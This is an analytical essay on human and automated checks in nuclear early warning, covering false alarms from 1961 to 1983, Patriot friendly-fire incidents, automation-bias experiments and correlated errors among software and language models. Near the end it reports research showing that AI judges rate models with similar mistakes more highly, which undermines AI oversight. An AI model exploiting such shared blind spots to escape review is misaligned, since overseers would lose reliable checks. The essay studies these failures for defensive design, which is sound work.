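By Petrov's own account, the system reported five missiles, too few for an American first strike to make sense. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new. Soviet ground radars gave no confirmation, but they could not detect a missile until some minutes after a satellite had. Petrov had to decide within those minutes, so the lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence at first and became strong only later. He reported a malfunction to his superiors. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) describes this as defiance of protocol, a claim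 that also rests on Petrov's later testimony.

Petrov could not launch a missile himself. If he had endorsed the warning, it would still have been checked against radar and reviewed by more senior officers and the Soviet leadership before any launch. No one knows how those officers and leaders would have responded.

Across the three episodes, people acted at all four kinds of step, although the authorising and executing steps involved only precautions.

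| Alarm | What people did | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Tested a simulated attack on live computers | Input |
| November 1979 | Compared the display with satellites and radars | Checking |
| November 1979 | Sent up fighters and a command aircraft | Authorising and executing |
| 3 June 1980 | Compared displays with sensors and with one another | Checking |
| 3 June 1980 | Ordered bomber crews to start engines, and started them | Authorising and executing |
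| 6 June 1980 | Reran the faulty configuration on live lines | Input |
| 6 June 1980 | Rejected the displays for lack of sensor data | Checking |
| September 1983 | Judged the satellite alert implausible | Checking |
| September 1983 | Reported a malfunction to superiors | Input |

People stopped all the alarms by checking them, though they had also helped cause those of November 1979 and 6 June 1980 at the input stage.

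### Three things called human judgement

The "human judgement" in these incidents consisted of comparing independent sensors, using knowledge that was not in the sensor data, and in some cases departing from procedure. Software is better suited to some of these than to others.

Comparing sensors is the easiest check to automate, and in 1979 it was the only one that worked. Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the screens showed what an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles would look like. The simulation was built to be realistic, so the empty satellite display helped where common sense could not.

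The armed forces soon turned this comparison into a rule. Before June 1980, SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. According to a military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), SAC would now wait for NORAD to express confidence in the warning, or for data directly from the sensors. A computer could apply the part about sensor data. It would need data on whether each sensor was working and how soon after a launch that sensor should detect something, because a radar that detects nothing early on is weak evidence against an attack. Such checks can also fail. On 6 June, a program missed the fault because it was checking for the error engineers had seen three days before.

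In 1980, people judged the warnings partly by knowledge that did not come from sensors, and in 1983 such knowledge was central. Some of it is easy to put into a program, which could reject a report that 220 missiles had landed when nothing had exploded, or detect that two command posts were receiving different numbers from the same source. Petrov's argument about the five missiles relied instead on a view of what an attacker would want. A programmer could have written a rule to discount warnings of small attacks, but an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it by first firing a few missiles at the leadership. A current language model could probably produce Petrov's argument unprompted. However, nobody could measure how often such reasoning is right, whether it comes from a model or from Petrov, because there are no real nuclear attacks to test it on.

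Context can also mislead. The political situation in 1983 was alarming. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes a secret American review from 1990, which concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". A person or program that gave more weight to the political situation than to the number of missiles might have believed the satellite warning.

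Political context can make an alarm more or less likely to be real, but a good independent sensor can outweigh that context, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a false alarm occurs on one night in 1,000. On a quiet night, when the chance of a real attack is one in 100,000, the alarm is about 100 times as likely to be false as real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of attack is one in 100, the same alarm is about ten times as likely to be real as false. Now add an independent sensor that would miss only one real attack in 1,000. If that sensor is working and detects nothing, the alarm is about 100 times as likely to be false as real, even in the crisis.

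Departures from procedure are much rarer in the American documents. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated after 3 June reported that command-centre staff had acted "in accordance with established directives". One small exception occurred on 3 October 1979, when a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. A White House military aide noted that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a wider emergency call that included Brzezinski and Brown, but the officers only considered it.

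Software does not depart from procedure in this sense, because if its designers program it to withhold a warning when the evidence is poor, withholding the warning is part of the procedure. A machine-learning system may behave in ways its designers did not plan, but they have no reason to expect that behaviour to favour caution. The same is partly true of people, since an officer who is free to break the rules by withholding a warning is also free to break them by passing one on, and the famous cases are the ones in which the officer was right.

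### Was there a rescuer?

The World's account of 1983 credits a single doubting officer with preventing a launch. One objection to such accounts is that false alarms were routine, the system handled them as designed, and no individual saved anyone.

The evidence for the American cases is good. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980. Only four incidents in those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, had told Carter of seven false alarms since 1960, and each time NORAD had reported "no" confidence that an attack was under way. The State Department official Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, compared the warning computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct role in decisions to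 retaliate. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations made a similar argument about the Petrov incident, saying that no decision to use nuclear weapons could rest on a single warning system.

The usual reply is that the procedure consisted largely of people who were allowed to disbelieve the machines. On 3 June, the automatic parts of the response all moved towards readiness for war. Crews ran to bombers and a command aircraft took off, but officers stopped the response after assessing the warning. The rule requiring SAC to check sensor data before alerting its bombers was introduced after the alarms, but officers had already been making that check.

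Successes in calm conditions also don't prove that the procedure would have worked in worse ones. The National Security Archive summarises Sagan's argument that officials might have reacted more dangerously if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a period of high tension. Such a coincidence was plausible. In March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, Soviet forces fired missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that duty officers settled the matter in five minutes, once they knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. If the faulty chip had produced its 200 false missiles during those five minutes, the satellites would have shown real launches, and officers would have lost their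 quickest way to dismiss the display.

The objection is right about the American alarms, where several people at several posts did their jobs and none was indispensable. It is less convincing for 1983, because the Russian statement describes a rule for launching and doesn't show what frightened leaders would have done if their own duty officer had confirmed the warning. But the claim that Petrov broke the rules comes from Petrov himself, so the case is a weak basis for any general theory about disobedience. The better-documented lesson is that ordinary checking worked when officers were in a position to do it.

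### What the checks needed

The officers needed a second source of information that reached them by a different route. In 1980 SAC and the Pentagon could check the faulty chip's warnings against data from the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars, which fed all four command posts directly. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which passed on the results. When SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by the older northern radars, SAC had no direct feed from those radars to check and had to rely on the satellites or telephone NORAD. After 3 June the command centres kept a secure voice line open so that a person at one post could immediately contradict a false display at another.

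People also needed a few minutes to check a warning. In 1979, the first doubts arose after about one minute, and the formal finding came in less than six. A submarine close to the coast could have destroyed much of the warning network soon after that, so SAC crews started their engines before the checks were finished. This gained time at little risk because the crews could shut the engines down again, whereas no one could have recalled a launched missile.

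Finally, officers needed to be allowed to doubt the warnings. American procedure allowed this by requiring NORAD's commander to state a level of confidence and accepting "no" as an answer. Petrov had less protection and later said he was reprimanded over that night's paperwork. The Americans responsible for the system also worried that doubt could lead officers to miss a real attack. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers busy tracing stray data could have recognised a real attack that arrived at the same time. The two false alarms in June 1980 did not test this, because on both days the sensors detected no attack and the officers were right to doubt the display.

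## Whether people still check software that is usually right

The officers who stopped the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were willing to believe that a machine was wrong. Whether their successors would doubt much better software depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice or believes a false report, as a watch officer could by endorsing a false alarm. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, so an officer could miss an attack that the software failed to report. Time pressure makes such errors more likely, but people also make them without it. The British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system so completely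 that 736 of its branch managers were wrongly prosecuted for embezzlement.

An operator should usually defer to a program that identifies aircraft better than the operator does, so relying on a machine is not in itself a bias. That trust is justified as long as it matches how often the program is right in the current conditions. People can also trust a program too little and reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

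It can be hard to tell afterwards whether people trusted a system too much or too little. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, cites the same disaster as a case of too much trust in the machine.

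### The paradox of a clean record

Petrov doubted the satellite alert of 1983 partly because the system was new and, according to Messmer (2025) in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, relatively untested. Another account from Chatham House adds that he knew from experience that Soviet warning systems were patchy. After twenty years without a false alarm, he would have had less reason to doubt the satellites and might have passed the warning on. Making a system more reliable can therefore weaken the human check on it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) worries that a future officer in Petrov's position would be overconfident in an AI system and leave the judgement to it.

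Some of the extra trust would be justified, because when false alarms are rarer, each alarm is more likely to be real. But people judge a warning system almost entirely by the nights when it correctly reports nothing, and they learn little from those nights about how likely an alarm is to be real. In the invented example used earlier, the chance of a real attack on a quiet night was one in 100,000. If engineers cut false alarms from one night in 1,000 to one in 10,000, an officer could easily serve for 25 years without seeing a false alarm, but the first alarm would still be about ten times as likely to be false as real.

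The better system may still be safer overall. If false alarms become ten times rarer and officers become three times as likely to believe each one, the danger from false alarms falls by 70%. But if officers go from believing one false alarm in fifty to believing all of them, the danger rises fivefold, even with false alarms ten times rarer.

Laboratory studies suggest that the paradox is real, though they can't show what those rates would be in a warning centre. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Horowitz describes an older experiment in which people monitoring a task alone did better than people with a very reliable but imperfect aid. Those with the aid missed events that it didn't flag, and sometimes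 followed its advice when it contradicted other indicators that were always right.

How much of the task the software does may matter as well as how accurate it is. The "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that as automation takes over more of a task, people perform better while it works and worse when it fails, because they have lost track of what is happening. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues report in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a meta-analysis of 18 studies found this pattern. Petrov's system reported launches and left him to work out what they meant. A newer one might merge satellite and radar data, estimate the probability of an attack and recommend a response. If the lumberjack effect holds in warning centres, an officer who depended on such a system would be worse than Petrov at recognising its mistakes.

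It is uncertain whether the effect holds in real workplaces, because few of the 18 studies involved professionals doing complex work. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for it among trained operators in a nuclear power plant simulation and found no support for it. Wickens and colleagues object that a valve in the simulated plant failed while the support software kept working, so the experiment did not test what happens when the software itself is wrong. They add that the operators' ratings of their own performance were consistent with the effect. Their objection is a good one, but it only removes a piece of evidence against the effect, and they accept that the question remains open.

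### Cadets and a simulated nuclear crisis

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each cadet had ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. The cadet made a first choice, usually received a suggestion from what was described as an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random. The researchers told cadets either that the source had been extensively tested and trained or that its testing and training were still under way. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same test in 2022.

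In the easier rounds, a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and members of the public in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

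Military training may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The public got 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five rounds measure skill only roughly.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice was well tested, and whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues treat this as well-calibrated trust. It would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment that description had no connection with whether the advice was right.

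The experiment is less informative about algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, but this figure appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

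An undergraduate thesis put people in a position closer to Petrov's. Its 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis they saw 25 warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

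Of the 35 participants whose AI had performed well in the first four crises, 11 (31.4%) ordered the strike. Of the 34 without an AI, 3 (8.8%) did. In the group whose AI had made one obvious mistake in an earlier crisis, 4 of 44 (9.1%) did. The groups were small, but the comparison bears on the paradox because four good results made people much more willing to follow bad advice, and one visible failure removed the effect.

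The thesis had no group that received the same assessment from a human expert, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to authority. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise. The participants could see every indicator the AI had supposedly used, whereas a real system might process thousands of signals that no officer could review in time. That would make deference more reasonable and mistakes harder to notice.

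A survey cannot reproduce the circumstances of a real watch officer, who has trained for the job, can telephone another command post and knows that a mistake could kill millions. This might make the officer more careful than a student in an experiment. But the officer may also be exhausted or frightened, and may have seen the system perform correctly for years instead of in four short exercises. The experiments show that a good record can produce misplaced trust, but the effect could be larger or smaller in a warning centre than in either experiment.

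### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it cannot fire until an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is a history of the system by an Army engineering psychologist who worked on it for more than 35 years. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use automatic mode, which engineers had adapted from a system for shooting down nuclear missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for people to control each stage of an interception. After the war, the Army was convinced that the system worked and reduced both the training and the experience of its crews. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on automatic mode, but the Army did not act on the warning.

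During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile homing in on its radar. Commanders then added a human step by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired automatically. There was no ballistic missile to find, and the interceptor's seeker locked on to a US Navy F-18. The two shoot-downs killed three aircrew.

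The second launch required an officer to give an order, and the officer gave it, but either did not know or had forgotten that it would cause the system to fire. Commanders had wanted a second look at each target, but this step allowed an officer to trigger a launch without deciding to shoot.

A Patriot crew could reasonably say that the system was almost always right, even though nearly one in five of its engagements was a mistake. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot units had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel estimated that Patriot units had millions of possible encounters with friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate could produce a disaster. Hawley counts eleven engagements of supposed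 missiles, two of which hit friendly aircraft.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The panel found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and Hawley also names unwarranted trust as a major cause. But the panel also blamed the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft, as well as poor links between air-defence units, and said there was often too little data to establish exact causes. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that exercises had already shown the identification system to be unreliable. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that the crews could not question what the sensors showed. More sceptical crews might have hesitated, but they would often have had little to check the display against.

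### Trust over time

Horowitz divides the life of a new technology into three periods. In the automation bias period, people think the technology works better than it does. Accidents and disappointments then lower their expectations while engineers keep improving the technology. This produces a trust gap, in which the technology works better than people think. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading ones were already a mature technology. With more experience, people reach the calibrated period, in which their expectations match the technology's performance.

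In nuclear warning, Horowitz sees the greatest danger in the first period, when officers might believe a faulty algorithm. The trust gap is also risky, because officers might ignore a good tool that could have exposed a false alarm or given leaders more time. Horowitz suggests that a small trust gap might be useful as a hedge against automation bias in detecting missile attacks. That is sensible when the software reports an attack, since most alarms outside a crisis will be false, but it is bad advice when the software reports that an alarm is false, because officers who doubt the software would then take the apparent attack more seriously.

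The order of the periods does not fit Petrov or Patriot well. Petrov distrusted his system when it was new. The Army was cautious about Patriot's automatic mode at first and became overconfident after an apparent success in war. Horowitz calls the model notional and accepts that individuals and organisations may follow different paths. Trust can also become miscalibrated long after a technology has matured, if engineers change the software or a force deploys it somewhere new. Patriot's automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 it operated among many friendly aircraft, so its earlier successes were a poor guide to how it would perform.

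### What training can change

Horowitz mainly recommends education and training, so that users know what an algorithm can and cannot do. A brief introduction may not be enough, and could even do harm. In earlier research, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with low levels of knowledge and experience of AI were the most overconfident in it.

Of the experiments described here, only the thesis deliberately varied what people experienced before the test. In that experiment, a single failure during practice was enough to remove the bias. This is encouraging, but the test followed in the same session, so the result doesn't show how long the effect would last in an officer who saw a simulated failure and then watched the real system work perfectly for most of a year.

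The Army's experience since 2003 is less encouraging. The Army added incidents like the two shoot-downs to its training and taught crews to question the system's identifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were still too short, crews moved on before becoming proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Training also does little about the monotony of the job, which an Army general described to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

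Overcorrecting is also risky. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. No more friendly aircraft were hit, but Hawley thinks many ballistic missiles would have arrived before the units got permission to fire. No more missiles came, so this was never tested.

### When a human step is still a check

An approval step works as a check only if the person is more likely to refuse a wrong recommendation than a right one. An operator who approves 99% of right recommendations and 98% of wrong ones adds almost nothing. One who refuses half of each catches errors no better than a coin toss, and also blocks half of the right recommendations. An armed force can measure both rates by planting wrong recommendations in exercises without warning the operators. It would need to do this after the software has been right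 for a long time, because that is when people are least likely to look for a mistake.

A poor result would not always mean that the operators were careless. Messmer cites reports that Israeli operators had too little time to verify targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the outcomes reflected how much error commanders had agreed to tolerate. If they are right, more attentive operators would have made little difference. Hawley found that the Army's requirement for "positive human control" of air defences often meant little more than having someone at the console.

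Operators are likely to refuse when they need to only if they have evidence that did not come from the recommendation and know from experience how the software fails. They must also be allowed to say no and understand what approval will lead to, which the officer who readied the Patriot launchers did not. The American missile-warning procedure of 1979 and 1980 met most of these conditions, since NORAD's commander could compare the display with sensor data and report no confidence in it. If an AI system merged the sensor data and supplied its own confidence level, the commander could still be required to give an answer, but that answer would be a check only if the commander had some way to reach a different one from the system's.

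## Independent checks and shared software

A second check on a warning is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong. This is called statistical independence. Two failures are independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Good checks usually agree because they are usually right, so agreement alone does not show that they depend on each other. The test is whether they make their mistakes on the same occasions.

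### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose every warning goes through three checks, and each check misses one error in 100. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same error is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses come from a shared fault that defeats all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure. That fault lets through one error in 1,000. The other misses are still independent and let through less than one more error in a million. About one error in 1,000 therefore gets past all three checks, a thousand times as many as before. Testing the checks one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would still miss one error in 100.

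Adding a fourth check with the same weakness, or improving the three checks against every other kind of error, leaves the figure at about one in 1,000. The total would fall to two in a million only if the shared fault accounted for no more than one in 10,000 of each check's misses. By the rule of three, showing that the fault is this rare would take about three million test errors with no joint failure from that cause.

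Specialists in nuclear command knew about this problem during the Cold War. In 1987 the physicist Ashton Carter, later a US defence secretary, considered how false data might lead to a launch. He thought several sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time unless they shared a failure mode, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018).

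### The lines that went dead in 1961

One common-cause failure had already sent American bombers to their runways. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a Washington newspaper report later released from CIA files, describes the scene at SAC's headquarters in Omaha. At five in the morning, lights on a signal board indicated a problem with the two giant radar stations that scanned the Arctic for missiles. Destroying those stations would have been a logical way to begin an attack. The officers tried to check with air-defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

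In theory, an accident could not cut all these links at once, because they had duplicate and even triplicate circuits. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered the bombers on alert to the runways. The lines came back after about four minutes, and the officers quickly learned that nobody had attacked the radars or Colorado Springs. The cause was apparently a design mistake that ran all the backup lines through one point, where the trouble occurred. Engineers then separated the lines.

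The Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified account of the radar network, shows how much effort went into keeping the longer routes separate. Messages from the Alaskan station could travel by microwave relay across western Canada, or by radio and undersea cable to Washington State and then by commercial telephone lines through California. Both routes ended at Colorado Springs, where NORAD's computers passed the data on to Omaha.

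The Pentagon never published the exact cause, and later accounts differ. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Threatening Coincidence* attributes the failure to one AT&T switch in Colorado. A blog, Disaster-Wise's *DEFCON Diaries* (2014), attributes it to a telephone technician's error that disabled a microwave link near Colorado Springs. These could describe the same fault, but neither is firmly documented. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation both write that SAC lost contact with three radar stations, although the third, in England, did not begin operating until September 1963.

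The belief that the lines were independent also made an attack seem more likely than it was. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three lines fails on one night in 1,000 and that the chance of an attack on any night is one in 100,000. If the lines are independent, an accident will cut all three on one night in a billion, so an officer who finds them all dead should think an attack 10,000 times more likely than an accident. But if all three lines pass through a relay that fails on one night in 10,000, an accident is ten times more likely than an attack.

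Power seems to have doubted the theory. Goldstein and Miller's *Accidental War* quotes a 1962 *New York Times* report that dates the incident to 24 November and says Power did not alert the president because he suspected a signal failure. There was also no intelligence that the Soviets were preparing a strike, although the Berlin crisis was at its height.

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung probably overstates the case when it says that only direct contact between an American bomber and one of the radar stations averted a response. Fryklund reports that Power had ordered the bombers to get ready but not to take off, and that crews already in the air would have turned back unless they received a further order. But if the bomber did make contact, the contact was an independent check, because the bomber's radio did not depend on the failed lines.

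A natural event can also disrupt several systems at once. In May 1967 a solar storm disturbed the early-warning radars. The stations were thousands of kilometres apart, but the storm affected them all because they all relied on radio waves. Air Force space-weather officers at NORAD had other evidence from observations of the Sun. The space physicist Delores Knipp told CBS News that the officers were still trying to convince their superiors of the cause while SAC was putting more aircraft on "ready to launch" status.

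Infrared satellites later added a sensor that worked on a different principle, but the sensors' reports increasingly passed through shared computers. NORAD began linking its warning systems into one network in 1972, according to the National Security Archive. Equipment at NORAD produced the false displays of both 1979 and 1980 while the sensors were working normally.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

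In 1961, an engineer with a good map could have found the point where the lines met. Shared faults in software are harder to find because two programs can fail together even if they share no code.

In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists hoped to get very reliable software by asking several people to write the same program separately, then using the output that most of the programs agreed on. This method, N-version programming, depends on separately written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

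Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The task came from an aerospace company. Each program read simulated radar data, decided whether an object was a threat and, if it was, signalled the launch of an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million simulated cases and compared their results with those of an older, heavily tested program.

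Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together. If they had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

The students had made the same mistakes while working separately. A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to check for 180. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in pure mathematics but can fail on a computer that rounds its numbers. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers could not alone explain the shared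 mistakes.

Voting still helped, but much less than an engineer who assumed independent failures would have expected. The average program failed about 700 times in a million cases, while groups of three that decided by majority failed about 40 times. Given the programs' individual failure rates, such groups would have failed about once if the failures had been independent.

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and three former students. They objected that the programmers had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available, and that they had found no evidence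 that the critics had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test for it on 20 other programs and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. Knight and Leveson added in their reply that even different faults can cause joint failures, because errors in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same difficult input.

The reply is convincing on independence, but the experiment has limits. A program failed a test case if any of its 241 results was wrong, so many of the failures may not have involved a wrong launch decision. The programs were also short, at most about 1,000 lines each. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this problem, and they did not reject N-version programming altogether.

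### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Companies that build language models train them on much of the same public text, use similar designs and then adjust the models with similar methods, whereas those students started from scratch.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. In one set of test results, covering 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

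The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would agree more than a third of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models on ten sets of questions and accounted for this by estimating how tempting each wrong answer was from the behaviour of other models. They measured how differently two models wrote by how well an ordinary compression program could shrink their texts together, since texts with common patterns compress better. The fifth of pairs that differed most on this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the fifth that differed least. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

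Forecasting is closer to what intelligence analysts do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, published in May, Spiro (2026) gave older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions from a forecasting website, all with known outcomes. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

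Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If two models gave a probability of 50% to every toss of a fair coin, their errors would be perfectly correlated even though neither had made a mistake. Part of the measured correlation must therefore come from events that were hard for anyone to predict. The correlation is still a reason not to treat three matching forecasts as three independent pieces of evidence.

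Running many copies of one model adds even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (June 2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues had ten copies of a small model bet against each other on the answers to quiz questions. The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70, so all ten together were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

That number follows from a short calculation. Suppose that *N* forecasters are equally accurate, that their errors have variance *s*², and that the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is

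*s*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*.

The average of *M* independent forecasters would have an error variance of *s*²/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

*M* = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

For ten copies and a correlation of 0.70, *M* is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10/7.3, or about 1.4. As *N* grows, *M* approaches 1/*r*, so at this correlation it cannot exceed about 1.43, however many copies are added.

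| Error correlation *r* | Worth of 3 forecasters | Worth of 10 forecasters | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The experiment matched the formula. As Begin and colleagues increased the number of copies from five to 40, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, no better than with a single copy. The correlation fell to 0.40 when they compared models from different developers, and to 0.44 when they asked copies of one model to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert.

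Much of the correlation came from a late stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they would on other subjects.

*M* describes how much averaging reduces error, not the chance that every check misses the same error, which is usually what matters for a safeguard. If two checks each miss one error in 100 and their misses have correlation *r*, the second will miss an error that the first has missed with probability 0.01 + 0.99*r*. That probability is about 70% when the correlation is 0.70 and about 11% when it is only 0.1, roughly the same as in the example where a tenth of the misses had a shared cause. A correlation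 that looks small is enough to raise the chance that every check misses an error from one in a million to about one in 1,000.

Shared errors matter most when one model reviews another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked models to mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a more accurate model from another company as 67% correct. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

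### From language models to sensor software

None of these correlations applies directly to a program that reads infrared or radar data. Such a program would learn from sensor recordings and simulations instead of public text, and its developers would have no reason to tune it to give answers that people like. The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did a job closer to this one, but students wrote them by hand in the 1980s.

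There is still reason to expect shared errors in sensor software. Nobody has a recording of a real nuclear attack, so two companies building launch detectors would probably have to use the same records of missile tests and similar simulations. If those left out a rare effect, such as the sun glare that caused the Soviet false alarm of 1983, both detectors could mistake it for a launch. Nobody knows how often this would happen, and a correlation of 0.7 from quiz questions doesn't help estimate it.

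An armed force could measure how independent two automated checks are. Goel and colleagues built on error consistency, a method researchers had used to compare the mistakes of image-recognition programs with those of people. This method measures how often two programs are both right or both wrong, beyond the agreement expected by chance. Two independent programs that are each right 90% of the time will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they will match in 82% of cases. If they match in 95%, their agreement is 13 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a score of 0.72. The same calculation works for radar and infrared classifiers, though it can cover only the situations in the test data.

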